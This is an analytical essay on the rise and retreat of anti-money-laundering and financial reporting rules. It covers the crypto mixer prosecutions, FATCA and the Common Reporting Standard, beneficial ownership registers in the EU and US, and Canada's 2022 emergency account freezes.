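Tornado Cash's pools ran by themselves, but the developers maintained the website most people used to reach them, and prosecutors treated the whole operation as one business from which the founders profited. The defense says that Storm maintained a lawful product used by ordinary people and that the prosecution would criminalize publishing software, in violation of the First Amendment. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that at an April 2026 hearing on whether the evidence was sufficient, one prosecutor seemed to imply that anyone whose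 coins had mixed with criminal coins in Tornado Cash might also be liable, which would cover every lawful user of the service.

Failla ended the hearing without a ruling. Prosecutors had asked her to schedule a retrial on the two deadlocked charges for October 2026. Those charges carry up to 40 years in prison, and the existing conviction carries up to five, according to CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm*.

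### Samourai Wallet

Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill created Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin wallet with a built-in mixing feature called Whirlpool. Users kept the keys to their coins throughout. Prosecutors alleged that the two men knowingly transmitted more than $237 million linked to drug trafficking, darknet markets and other crimes. Both pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. Rodriguez was sentenced to five years in prison, the maximum, and Hill to four, according to Reason's *Keonne Rodriguez on Bitcoin, Privacy, and Going to Prison* (2026). Rodriguez was due to report to prison in December 2025.

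Reason, a libertarian magazine sympathetic to Rodriguez, stresses that Samourai never took custody of anyone's coins, and that FinCEN had told prosecutors this meant it was not a money transmitting business. If so, FinCEN, which writes the rules, and the Justice Department, which prosecutes violations, disagreed about who was covered, and two developers went to prison under the department's broader reading. The disagreement matters less for the knowledge offense, which does not depend on FinCEN's registration rules.

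The facts were also worse for Samourai than for Tornado Cash. Samourai charged fees and ran the server that coordinated Whirlpool's mixes, which meant it could have shut Whirlpool down at any time. Prosecutors also cited a message in which Rodriguez described mixing as money laundering for Bitcoin. Rodriguez still says he broke no law. Because he and Hill pleaded guilty, no appeals court has ruled on their argument about custody. They had a strong reason to plead guilty, since prosecutors had also charged them with money laundering, which carried up to 20 years in prison.

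### Protection for developers in late 2026

The Justice Department's stated policy has become more favorable to developers. In April 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a memo that the department would stop targeting mixers and wallets for what their users do. That August, two weeks after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's criminal division, told an industry audience that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He said the department would not approve new charges of knowingly transmitting criminal money where software is truly decentralized, only automates transactions between users, and gives no third party custody and control of the assets.

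These statements bind nobody. Prosecutors asked to retry Storm after both of them, and a later administration can replace the policy without consulting Congress.

FinCEN has retreated in a similar way. In October 2023 it proposed to treat international mixing as a "class of transactions of primary money laundering concern". This was the first time it had proposed using section 311 of the PATRIOT Act against a type of transaction. Banks and exchanges would have had to report every such transaction they knew of, including wallet and IP addresses. The proposal defined a mixer to include any "code, tool, or function" that facilitates mixing, and it counted using a wallet only once, a common privacy habit, as mixing. It set no minimum amount, and Coinbase warned that firms would report transactions in bulk without suspecting any wrongdoing.

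FinCEN withdrew this proposal together with the one on wallets. According to The Block, FinCEN accepted that the broad definition could discourage legitimate activity, but it still believes that criminals use mixers to obstruct investigations, and it may act again. The Treasury had told Congress in March 2026 that it recommended no new restrictions on noncustodial mixers (Crypto Valley Journal's *FinCEN abandons its planned crypto travel rule* (2026)). But in the same report, it asked Congress to define which participants in decentralized finance should have AML duties, and to give it a further power under section 311 to block or set conditions on certain cryptocurrency transfers (Live Bitcoin News' *Treasury backs crypto mixer privacy in 2026 report* (2026)).

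A federal statute would give developers firmer protection, but Congress has not passed one. The CLARITY Act, a broad bill on cryptocurrency markets, passed the House by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. The final Senate text would have protected software developers from certain registration requirements, according to Lowenstein Crypto's *Crypto Brief*. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49–50 on taking up the bill, which needed 60 votes to proceed. Andy Barr, a Republican senator-elect, called in December for liability protection for developers but acknowledged that the next Congress will contain more skeptics of cryptocurrency (MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026)).

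Two days after the vote, Commodity Futures Trading Commission staff said they would not recommend action against qualifying companies that make passive trading software, including wallets their users control, for failing to register as brokers. This relief concerns derivatives trading and does not affect the criminal statute used against Storm and Rodriguez.

### From intermediaries to the people who build tools

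AML rules work through intermediaries. Once exchanges had to identify customers, criminals and people who disliked surveillance had more reason to use services without an intermediary. Officials saw those services as a gap in the rules. Since there was no intermediary to regulate, they proposed the wallet and mixing rules for the exchanges and banks on either side of these services, and brought criminal charges against people who had built the tools.

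The government has a serious case for doing this. If a thief can avoid every identity check by choosing software without an operator, the checks mainly burden people who have nothing to hide. North Korea's use of the software is also much harder for the developers to defend than an ordinary tax evader's, because the stolen money goes to a state with nuclear weapons.

The developers reply that publishing a tool is not running a business. Someone who has released a program and cannot control it has no customer to identify and no account to close, so an AML duty would amount to a ban on releasing it. This argument is strong for the unchangeable pools of Tornado Cash but much weaker for a website or server that a company runs for a fee, because the company can refuse a user. A workable law could make people's duties proportional to what they can still refuse or switch off, although this would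 give developers another reason to give up control early.

Pressure on developers grew through 2023 and eased from 2025. FinCEN first covered exchanges and custodial mixers. Between 2020 and 2023, the government proposed the wallet and mixing rules, sanctioned Tornado Cash and charged its developers. From 2025 it gave up the sanctions and both proposals. An appeals court forced it to drop the sanctions, but it withdrew the proposals without a court order, after objections from the industry and under an administration friendly to it. Cryptocurrency companies had the money and the motive to fight, much as banks and their customers did in 1999, and Coinbase paid for the lawsuit that ended the sanctions. People who rent computing power may not have an ally with the same interest in defending them.

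## FATCA and duties imposed on foreign banks

US regulators normally have no authority over a foreign bank without an American branch. FATF listing puts pressure on such a bank through its own government, while the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 puts pressure on the bank directly. The act requires American payers to withhold 30 percent of certain payments to any foreign financial institution that has not agreed to report its American customers.

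FATCA is a tax law. The United States taxes its citizens on their worldwide income even if they live abroad, but the IRS usually had to know whom it was looking for before it could ask another country about an account. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping Americans hide money and paid $780 million to settle criminal charges. Congress passed FATCA the next year to help pay for a jobs bill.

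### What a foreign bank must do

FATCA covers banks, brokers, investment funds and insurers whose policies have a cash value, according to Mondaq's *EU Court Of Justice To Examine GDPR Compliance Of FATCA-Related Bank Data*, though regulations exempt many categories. An institution that complies goes through these steps:

1. It registers with the IRS and gets an identification number, which shows American payers that they need not withhold.
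2. It searches its files for signs that a customer is American, such as a US address or birthplace, and asks those customers for a tax form.
3. Each year it reports the name, address, taxpayer number, account number and balance of its American customers, along with payments from the account. It may leave out accounts of $50,000 or less. It must also report foreign companies with substantial American owners.
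4. If a customer refuses to provide the information, it may have to withhold 30 percent of certain payments to them or close the account.

American customers must declare the same accounts on their tax returns, so the IRS can check the returns against the banks' reports. Under agreements that most countries later signed, banks can look for American customers largely in the files they already keep under AML and KYC rules. Records that banks collected to detect money laundering therefore also help the IRS find undeclared accounts.

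### Why a bank with 40 American customers complies

The charge applies to interest, dividends and other income from US sources. As enacted, it also covered the full proceeds of selling US shares and bonds, according to Justia (2013), but the Treasury proposed dropping that part in 2018.

Suppose an Austrian bank has 100,000 customers, 40 of them American, and earns $300 a year from each American. It owns $500 million of US bonds that pay 4 percent interest, or $20 million a year. Complying with FATCA costs it $400,000 a year. These numbers are invented and exclude any refund the bank could claim under a tax treaty.

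| The bank's choice | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- |
| Search for Americans and report them | $400,000 |
| Refuse | $6 million in withheld interest |
| Close the 40 accounts and refuse | $6 million in withheld interest and $12,000 in lost earnings |

The cost of refusing depends on a bank's American investments and hardly at all on its number of American customers. At these prices, complying is cheaper for any bank with more than about $33 million of US bonds. The bank could sell its bonds, but it would then leave the world's largest bond market. Foreign banks that comply may also have to withhold tax from certain payments to those that don't, according to the IRS's *FATCA information for foreign financial institutions and entities*.

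The registration figures fit this reasoning. By March 2021 about 380,000 institutions had registered, but only a quarter had ever reported an account, according to *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance* (2022), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who audits the IRS. Some of the others had registered even though they had no reportable American customers. Payers still withheld over $4 billion from institutions outside the system between 2014 and 2022.

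This leverage exists because banks everywhere want dollars and US securities, much as cloud companies everywhere want advanced American chips.

### Privacy law and the intergovernmental agreements

In 2010 most countries did not let their banks disclose customers' accounts to the IRS, according to IRS officials. A bank therefore had to break its own country's law or lose 30 percent of its American income. The Treasury resolved this by negotiating intergovernmental agreements, which come in two models:

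- Under Model 1, the bank reports to its own tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS.
- Under Model 2, the bank reports directly to the IRS, and its government removes the legal obstacles.

By June 2020 the Treasury had 99 Model 1 agreements and 14 Model 2 agreements. Banks in Model 1 countries sent 87 percent of the reports for 2016 to 2019.

The agreements also turned an American demand into domestic law in other countries. Belgium passed a statute in December 2015 that requires its banks to supply the data, so a bank that refuses now breaks Belgian law as well. Over a hundred governments changed their rules to protect their banks, although Congress had threatened only the banks.

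Some Model 1 agreements are reciprocal, but the United States sends less information than it receives. For example, it tells partner countries how much interest their residents earn at American banks, but not their account balances.

### The Common Reporting Standard

Other governments wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. In 2014 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard, under which governments automatically exchange account data every year. Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 countries and territories now take part. According to the OECD, the exchanges in 2022 covered about 123 million accounts holding around €12 trillion.

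The Common Reporting Standard adapts FATCA's method. Banks look for customers who are tax residents of another participating country, whatever their citizenship. A French citizen who lives and pays tax in Spain is therefore reported to Spain. The standard lacks FATCA's 30 percent charge, so each government enforces it through domestic penalties, and participating countries review one another. It also has no general exemption for individuals with small accounts, so it covers many people whom FATCA would leave out.

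The United States has not adopted the Common Reporting Standard. It already receives data on its own taxpayers through FATCA, so joining would mainly help other governments. Joining would also require US banks to collect more information about foreign customers. A Brazilian who holds an account through a company may now have more secrecy in the United States than in Switzerland.

### What the IRS did with the data

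When Congress passed FATCA, its tax staff estimated that the law would raise $8.7 billion by fiscal 2020. By then, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS had spent nearly $574 million on it and assessed taxpayers $14 million.

Those figures overstate the gap. The $14 million excludes the 30 percent withholding and the tax paid by people who began to declare foreign income because they expected their bank to report them. The latter could be large, but the IRS has never measured it.

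The IRS also had trouble using the reports. Of the reports for 2016 to 2019, 56 percent had no valid taxpayer number, which made them hard to match with tax returns. The IRS also could not give auditors accurate balances, because some reports had currency conversion errors or a misplaced decimal point.

TIGTA's later audit, *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026), examined what the IRS did about people with the largest undeclared accounts. The IRS had found 405 taxpayers who appeared not to have filed the required form. It referred 164 for possible examination but examined only 12, citing limited resources. Five of the 12 owed a total of $39.7 million in additional tax and $80,000 in penalties. The IRS sent letters to the other 241 taxpayers, 34 of whom later amended their returns and reported nearly $1.4 million in additional tax. None of the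 241 had to pay the $10,000 penalty for not filing.

The audit lists nearly $6.2 trillion in foreign balances for the 405 taxpayers, but three of them account for almost $6 trillion, which is surely a data error. TIGTA left those three out of its averages, but the 164 referred taxpayers still averaged $1.3 billion each in undeclared accounts, which is also hard to believe given the known errors. Some of the apparent worst offenders may owe nothing. But five examinations brought in almost $8 million each, so the IRS probably gave up a good deal of money by doing so few.

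Total spending on FATCA had reached almost $683 million by fiscal 2024. TIGTA recommended that the IRS measure whether FATCA improves compliance, and the IRS refused. The IRS says FATCA provides data for its other work, but it could not give the auditors figures to support this.

### Evidence that offshore evasion fell

Defenders of information exchange point to how much wealth is held offshore. The economist Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2013 that about 8 percent of the world's household financial wealth was in tax havens, most of it undeclared. An IRS official told the Senate in 2021 that Americans had reported $3.7 trillion in foreign assets for 2017, of which $2 trillion was in countries known for tax evasion. Much of that money may be fully taxed, but the IRS could not check without a second source.

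Several studies have found that people move money when they expect their bank to report it. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) used confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements on deposits in tax havens, broken down by the depositors' country. They compared deposits before and after a country and a haven signed a treaty to share information on request. A treaty between, say, France and Switzerland reduced French deposits in Switzerland by about 11 percent. But most of the money moved to havens with fewer treaties, so little of it appears to have returned to the depositors' home countries.

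The Common Reporting Standard was meant to close those escape routes. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage (2020) compared foreigners' deposits in offshore centers with those in other countries as the standard came into force. They estimated that the standard reduced offshore deposits by 11.5 percent. They also found signs that some money had moved to the United States.

Lisa De Simone, Rebecca Lester and Kevin Markle (2020) looked for Americans who invest in US shares through tax havens, which makes them appear as foreigners in the statistics. After FATCA, investment in US shares from these havens fell by between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion relative to investment from other countries.

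The best evidence on revenue comes from Johannesen and four colleagues (2020), who studied American tax returns from around the time of the enforcement campaign that began in 2008. They estimate that the campaign led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion and raised an extra $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion in tax each year. Congress expected FATCA to raise about that much. But most of the disclosures came before any foreign bank had sent a FATCA report, so prosecutions and the UBS settlement were responsible for much of the effect.

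Together, the studies are good evidence that bank reporting reduces hidden deposits. They are weaker evidence that it increases tax collection, because a depositor can respond by buying property or opening an account in a country that doesn't report.

### Americans abroad

The Austrian bank in the example complies because of its bonds, but it still has to decide whether to keep its American customers. If each one brings in $300 a year and requires $500 of extra paperwork, the bank saves money by turning them away.

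GAO reported in 2019 that foreign banks had closed Americans' accounts or refused to open them because of FATCA's costs. Its evidence for the refusals came from interviews, so it doesn't show how common they are. The State Department approved 4,449 requests to give up US citizenship in 2016, up from 1,601 in 2011, and GAO attributed the increase partly to these banking difficulties. EU law gives legal residents, including Americans, a right to a basic payment account, but not to a mortgage or an investment account.

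FATCA is especially hard on "accidental Americans", who are US citizens because they were born in the country but have no other real tie to it. Many have no Social Security number. Since 2020 the IRS has not required banks in Model 1 countries to close an account immediately because the number is missing, and they can enter a code showing that a US birthplace is the only sign that the customer is American. TIGTA worried that the codes would give banks an excuse to keep leaving the number out, which would make the reports less useful for finding evaders.

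### The Belgian case

In 2020 a Belgian bank asked a customer, an accidental American whom court documents call JC, to fill in a US tax form. JC and an association of accidental Americans complained to Belgium's data protection authority that sending their data to the IRS violated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The authority agreed in May 2023 and prohibited the transfers. According to Agence Europe, a Brussels court annulled that decision in December because the authority had not adequately explained why it disregarded its own inspection report, which had found the transfers lawful. In April 2025 the authority again ruled against the transfers. Agence Europe called this another ban, but according to PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA* (2026), the decision gave the finance ministry a year to bring the transfers into line with the GDPR. The government appealed again, and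 in late 2025 the Brussels court referred 13 questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

The complainants mainly argue that Belgium sends data on every American account holder without any sign that the person has evaded tax. *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) also notes that the agreement sets no limit on how long the data may be kept, and that banks may choose whether to exempt accounts under $50,000. The referring court asks whether the agreement can be justified if the United States does not offer effective reciprocity.

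The Belgian government, which signed its FATCA agreement in 2014, relies on an article of the GDPR that keeps older international agreements in force if they complied with the EU law of the time. It also cites France's highest administrative court, which upheld the French agreement in 2019. The Brussels judges found that ruling unpersuasive, partly because of a 2022 Court of Justice decision in a Latvian case. The Court held that tax authorities may not collect personal data "in a general and undifferentiated manner", a description that seems to fit FATCA reporting.

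The Court of Justice has not yet ruled, and PPC Land expects a judgment in 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, the association also hopes other routes will help. Accidental Americans in Belgium can use a new online tool to ask for their data to be erased (The Brussels Times, *Sharing tax records with US*). In October 2026, the leader of a group that represents them asked the EU's data protection board to confirm that its limits on large-scale transfers will still apply to tax data under a draft EU law (Pinner, 2026, *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps*).

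Winning in court could leave accidental Americans worse off for a time. If courts struck down the agreements, Mondaq warns, European banks could come directly under the American rules. They would again have to choose between breaking privacy law and losing 30 percent of their US income, and some would probably refuse customers born in the United States to avoid that choice.

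## Registers of company owners and the privacy rulings against them

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice, which will decide the Belgian case, struck down on privacy grounds a rule that let anyone look up who owned a company. In 2025 the US Treasury went further and exempted nearly every company from reporting its owners. These are the clearest retreats so far from the expansion of AML rules.

### Why shell companies defeat bank checks

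A shell company exists on paper but does little or no business. Suppose a building contractor owes his workers $200,000 in wages. He forms a shell company, moves his money into it, and asks his cousin to sign the bank's forms as its manager and only owner. The bank checks the cousin's passport, which is genuine, and opens the account. The bank has followed every step of its identification program but identified the wrong person. The 2016 due diligence rule makes banks ask who owns a company, but they can usually rely on the company's answer.

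A beneficial ownership register is a government database of the people who own or control companies. Congress required a US register when it passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. The Act required a company to give FinCEN the full name, date of birth, address and government ID of anyone who owned at least 25 percent of it or had substantial control over it. The company also had to report any change within 30 days, as Judge Brasher explains in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025), a federal appeals court ruling on the Act.

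The contractor could lie to the register too, but he would risk penalties, and an investigator could look up the company without first finding out where it banks. The United States particularly needed such a register. Congress found that people form more than two million corporations and limited liability companies there each year, mostly in states that do not ask who the owners are.

### Public access in the European Union

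EU law kept ownership registers mainly for the authorities until the fifth anti-money-laundering directive, adopted in 2018, opened them to the public. Luxembourg set up its register under a 2019 law. A Luxembourg company called Sovim and a company owner known as WM each applied to restrict public access to their information in the register, according to Mondaq's *Overview of relevant points from the ECJ judgment and its further implications*. Their disputes reached a Luxembourg court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was valid.

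On 22 November 2022, in *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers*, the Court ruled that the provision on public access was invalid. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Publishing owners' details interferes with two rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, respect for private life and the protection of personal data.
2. Open access makes the interference worse, because anyone can read the details, keep a copy and pass it on (PwC's *EU money laundering directive* quotes this part).
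3. The interference could be lawful only if it was limited to what was strictly necessary and was proportionate to the directive's aim of preventing money laundering and terrorist financing.
4. Access for everyone, in all cases, failed both tests, according to the Court's press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022).

The third step has two tests. A measure is not strictly necessary if a less intrusive one would achieve the same aim. Even the least intrusive measure that works can be disproportionate if its harm to privacy outweighs its benefits.

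After the ruling, companies still had to report their owners, and the authorities could still read the entries. Reporters and anti-corruption campaigners lost the most, because they cannot issue subpoenas and had relied on the public's right of access. Their best argument is that outsiders sometimes find what officials miss or prefer not to pursue. In 2016, many hidden owners came to light only through a leak, the Panama Papers. But a fully open register gives extortionists the same access as reporters, and nobody can recall copies of the entries once they have spread.

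The judgment lends some support to the Belgian complainants' case, since they also object to a rule that covers everyone without distinction. But it doesn't settle their case, because FATCA data go to tax authorities, not to the public.

### The American register and its on-off deadline

The US register was never open to the public. Its opponents objected mainly to the cost and to making small businesses report to the federal government at all.

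The Act exempted banks, insurers and many other regulated firms, as well as any company with more than 20 employees and over $5 million in annual sales. The reporting duty therefore fell mostly on small firms, nearly 33 million of them, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. FinCEN had estimated that initial reports would cost companies $21.7 billion in labor in the first year, or about $660 each. For each year after that, it estimated $3.3 billion for initial reports from new companies and $2.3 billion for updates.

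Existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to file. Four weeks before the deadline, a federal court in Texas blocked the Act nationwide, and the filing requirement was repeatedly reinstated and suspended over the following months. The table draws on Land Line's *BOI reporting* and FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025).

| Date | Event | Did US companies have to file? |
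| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 December 2024 | A Texas court blocks the Act nationwide | No |
| 23 December 2024 | An appeals court lifts the block | Yes |
| 26 December 2024 | A different panel of the same appeals court restores it | No |
| 7 January 2025 | A second Texas court suspends the reporting rule in another case | No |
| 23 January 2025 | The Supreme Court lifts the first court's order | No, because the second order still stands |
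| 18 February 2025 | The second court suspends its own order | Yes, by 21 March |
| 2 March 2025 | The Treasury says it will not enforce the duty against US companies | Only on paper |
| 26 March 2025 | FinCEN exempts US companies in an interim rule | No |

The courts made it easier for the Treasury to give up enforcement but did not compel it to, since no nationwide court order was in force at the time. Without the December order, the deadline would have passed almost three weeks before the new administration took office on 20 January, and many more companies would already have filed.

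### How the Treasury exempted almost everyone

The Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a "class of entities" if reports from them would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to investigators. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing. In March 2025 all three agreed to exempt every company formed in the United States.

FinCEN said it was weighing the costs and benefits again because the administration had changed. It argued that the vast majority of small American businesses are legitimate and owned by hard-working taxpayers. That is surely true, but it is a weak reason to think the reports are useless, because the register was meant to help find the few illegitimate businesses.

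The rule also excused foreign companies from naming their American owners. In August 2026 the Treasury made the exemptions permanent with small changes and announced that it would delete what US persons had already reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business*, 2026). In a lawsuit that Land Line describes, 20 states and the District of Columbia say that fewer than 30,000 companies still have to report, and that even those could avoid reporting by creating an American subsidiary to do their US business.

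Critics trace the decision to Elon Musk, who was then leading the administration's cost-cutting drive. A comedian begged him on X to have the Act scrapped, and Musk replied that he could look into it. The Treasury dropped enforcement a day later, but FinCEN had already announced plans to revise the rule on 18 February. The exchange may have affected how far the Treasury went, though La Opinión's *El comentario de Musk que puso en riesgo 15 millones de registros* (2026) notes that nobody has shown Musk ordered or arranged the change.

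### The Act survives in court

The businesses that had challenged the Act eventually lost. The main case came from National Small Business United, an association that represents over 65,000 businesses, and Isaac Winkles, who manages property with three full-time employees. In 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled for them because he found that forming a company is not commerce, so Congress had no power to regulate it, and he did not rule on their privacy claim.

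The appeals court reversed that ruling in December 2025. Brasher reasoned that the Act regulates companies after they form, and that it regulates economic activity by effectively banning anonymous business dealings. The court also held that a "uniform and limited reporting requirement" does not on its face violate the Fourth Amendment, which leaves open a later challenge to a particular use of the data. Brasher also cited *Shultz* for the point that federal reporting duties are common.

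More than two dozen Republican attorneys general urged the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the power to regulate corporations belongs to the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). Hunton's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* reports that the administration opposed them and defended the law, although it had just exempted almost everyone from it, and suggested that the exemption might have made the case moot. On 5 October 2026 the Court declined to hear the appeal and a second petition against the Act, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*.

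Two lawsuits now challenge the exemption. The states sued in Oregon on 27 October. They argue that Congress did not authorize FinCEN to exempt more than 99.9 percent of the companies it had decided to cover, and that FinCEN did not properly explain why it abandoned its earlier findings, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. On 19 November the chief prosecutors of Hennepin County, Minnesota, and Pima County, Arizona, brought a similar case in Washington.

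The result may depend on whether "all domestic companies" can count as a "class of entities". The Treasury can argue that the phrase is broad. The states can reply that Congress would hardly have passed a reporting law with a long list of exemptions and then let one official cancel it. The states probably have the better argument. The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026), also thinks the case casts doubt on FinCEN's power to reverse almost all of the Act's requirements.

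### Deleting 15 million reports

US companies had filed about 15 million reports before the exemption, and FinCEN plans to delete them all at once by February 2027. This goes further than its withdrawal of proposals on cryptocurrency, which came before it had collected any information.

The plan may be unlawful even if the exemption is lawful. The newsletter writer davidlopezkurtz, in *Shall Be Maintained*, points to a section of the Act that requires FinCEN to keep ownership information for at least five years after a company ceases to exist. The Treasury could answer that the section doesn't apply to an exempt company because it is no longer a "reporting company". But many of these companies filed when they were still required to report, and the duty to keep the information falls on FinCEN rather than the companies.

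The National Archives, which decides when federal agencies may destroy records, has proposed a schedule that would permit the deletion. A bipartisan group of 19 attorneys general filed an objection on 30 November, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Proposed Destruction of Millions of Corporate* (2026). The states have asked the Oregon court to stop the deletion while their case continues. It is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting the records, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

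Deleting the data saves companies very little, since they have already paid to file it. But it protects owners from later theft of the data and from a future government finding a new use for it. Unlike a promise to limit how the data is used, this protection doesn't depend on whoever runs the database next.

### What investigators lost

The two county prosecutors say the records would help them pursue wage theft, fraud, organized retail theft and cartel money. According to CBS News, they mainly argue that the information has to be collected beforehand because nobody can know in advance which companies will deserve scrutiny. Without it, they say, investigators must subpoena one bank after another and often get thin or inaccurate answers.

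A section 314(a) request is quicker, but it must concern terrorist financing or money laundering, so a county prosecutor with an ordinary wage theft case would not usually qualify. Banks still collect owners' names, though less often since February 2026. The federal government has therefore relaxed the rules behind both of its main sources of ownership information within about a year and a half.

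The Treasury replies that "indiscriminate collection" of owners' names would not give investigators highly valuable information, and that the rollback saves businesses billions of dollars a year. There was little chance to learn whether the register was useful, because it had operated for just over a year, courts kept suspending the filing deadlines, and fewer than half of the covered companies had filed.

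The prosecutors have a point, but their argument has no obvious limit, because almost any record might help solve a crime that nobody has noticed yet. Justice Douglas made the same objection to the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974. The prosecutors' argument is stronger for companies than for people, because the state gives companies legal privileges, including protection of their owners from personal liability, and it seems reasonable to ask who receives them.

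### What made the two retreats possible

Fewer people could read company ownership data after the European ruling, and the American rule exempted most of the companies that had been required to supply it.

In Europe, two claimants with little political weight won because the Charter gave them privacy rights that a court could weigh against the directive's purpose, and because the Court was willing to strike down EU legislation that failed the test. American businesses also made a privacy claim, but the appeals court rejected it because it thought the Act required little information and treated everyone alike. The third-party doctrine was not the reason, since the Act required the companies themselves to provide the information.

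The American opponents succeeded through politics. They were numerous and spread across every state, and the duty was new and visible to them. Shop owners knew they had to file a form and could face steep penalties if they didn't, whereas bank customers seldom learn of suspicious activity reports. But the Act had passed with support from both parties, and bills to repeal it have not become law. Marco Rubio, now the Secretary of State, had championed the Act, and the Republican senator Chuck Grassley still objects to the rollback. The opponents also needed a sympathetic administration and a clause that let it act without Congress. In 1970 Congress gave the Treasury wide discretion over bank reporting, which later secretaries mostly used to add duties. The exemption clause of 2021 gave the Treasury similar discretion to remove duties.

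The European retreat should last longer than the American one, because EU lawmakers cannot restore general public access by passing the same rule again. An American administration can restore the reporting duty by regulation, as the government acknowledged to the Supreme Court. If FinCEN has deleted the 15 million reports by then, the companies will have to file them again.

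## Canada's account freezes of 2022

The disputes over ownership registers concerned what a government may learn and publish. In February 2022 Canada's government went further and ordered financial firms to stop serving anyone who took part in certain protests. The firms froze about 280 accounts, credit cards and other products, and released them all within nine days of the order taking effect. Two courts have since ruled that the government had no authority to do this, and the Supreme Court of Canada has agreed to hear the government's appeal.

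### The convoy and the border blockades

From 15 January 2022, truck drivers entering Canada had to be fully vaccinated against COVID-19. A convoy of truckers and supporters set out from the Pacific coast in protest and reached Ottawa on 28 January with hundreds of vehicles. They blocked downtown streets, blasted their horns and said they would stay until governments dropped every COVID-19 mandate. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), many protesters were peaceful, but there were reports of harassment and assaults, and the protesters outnumbered the Ottawa police.

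Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge between Windsor and Detroit. The bridge carries over C$390 million in trade a day, according to the Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* (2026), the government's request for a Supreme Court hearing. Police cleared the bridge on 13 February. The next morning they raided the blockade at Coutts, Alberta, where they seized 14 firearms and charged four people with conspiracy to commit murder.

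Later that day the government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act, a 1988 law that no government had used before. On 15 February it issued regulations that banned public assemblies likely to breach the peace, for example by seriously disrupting traffic or trade. The regulations also banned traveling to such an assembly or giving property to people taking part. A second instrument, the Emergency Economic Measures Order, dealt with money.

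### How the Order worked

The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) is about two pages long. It applied to any "designated person", meaning anyone engaged "directly or indirectly" in an activity that the new regulations prohibited. The government published no list of names. The Order worked as follows:

1. Banks, credit unions, insurers, securities dealers, money transmitters, crowdfunding platforms and payment firms had to check continually whether they held a designated person's property.
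2. If they did, they had to stop dealing in that property and stop providing the person with financial services. Existing insurance policies stayed in force, except those on vehicles at a banned protest.
3. They had to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) "without delay" about the property and any transactions involving it.
4. Federal, provincial and territorial bodies could give the firms information that would help them apply the Order.
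5. Nobody could sue a firm for complying.

Neither the freeze nor the disclosure required a warrant. The firms and the police did not have to notify the customer, and the Order gave the customer no way to appeal. Superintendent Denis Beaudoin of the RCMP told a parliamentary committee that police must normally apply to a court to freeze someone's assets (transcript on openparliament.ca).

Suppose a welder from northern Ontario parked his truck outside Parliament. The police identified him from the truck, and the RCMP sent his name to the banks. His bank found a checking account, a credit card and a savings account he shared with his wife, who had stayed at home. It froze all three and told the RCMP about them. He might have learned of the freeze only when his card stopped working. His wife would have lost access to the savings too, because the Order made no exception for joint accounts. The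 government later defended this in court, arguing that protesters could otherwise have kept using the money through the other account holder.

The Order contained no procedure for customers to get their accounts back. The duty to freeze an account lapsed once its holder stopped taking part in the protests, but a bank could not easily tell when that had happened. In practice the banks waited for the RCMP, which began telling them around 21 February that it no longer believed the people it had named were breaking the rules. The government revoked the emergency on 23 February, which also ended the Order.

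### How many accounts, and how the banks got the names

Isabelle Jacques, an assistant deputy minister at the finance department, gave the best official figures when she testified to a parliamentary committee soon afterwards. Financial firms had told her department that they had frozen about 280 products, including accounts, credit cards and lines of credit. These held about C$8 million, of which C$3.8 million was at a single payment firm. All the products were available again by 24 February.

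The Federal Court of Appeal gives a slightly lower figure of about 257 accounts, possibly because Jacques counted credit products as well as accounts. The court says the freezes resulted from information the RCMP sent to financial firms about 57 people and organizations.

The first list had the names of 14 or 15 people whom the Ottawa and Ontario police considered influential in the protest, according to RCMP testimony in Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2022). The RCMP later added information about trucks and other vehicles in downtown Ottawa. It did not contact the suspects before sharing their details.

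The banks also had some discretion. According to True North, a small Canadian news outlet, Jacques told the later public inquiry that the banks vetted the names they received and decided whether to freeze accounts. They were supposed to look for designated persons themselves too, but the Order did not specify how. When they asked the RCMP for help, it told them to "leverage the news" and use information from the internet and social media.

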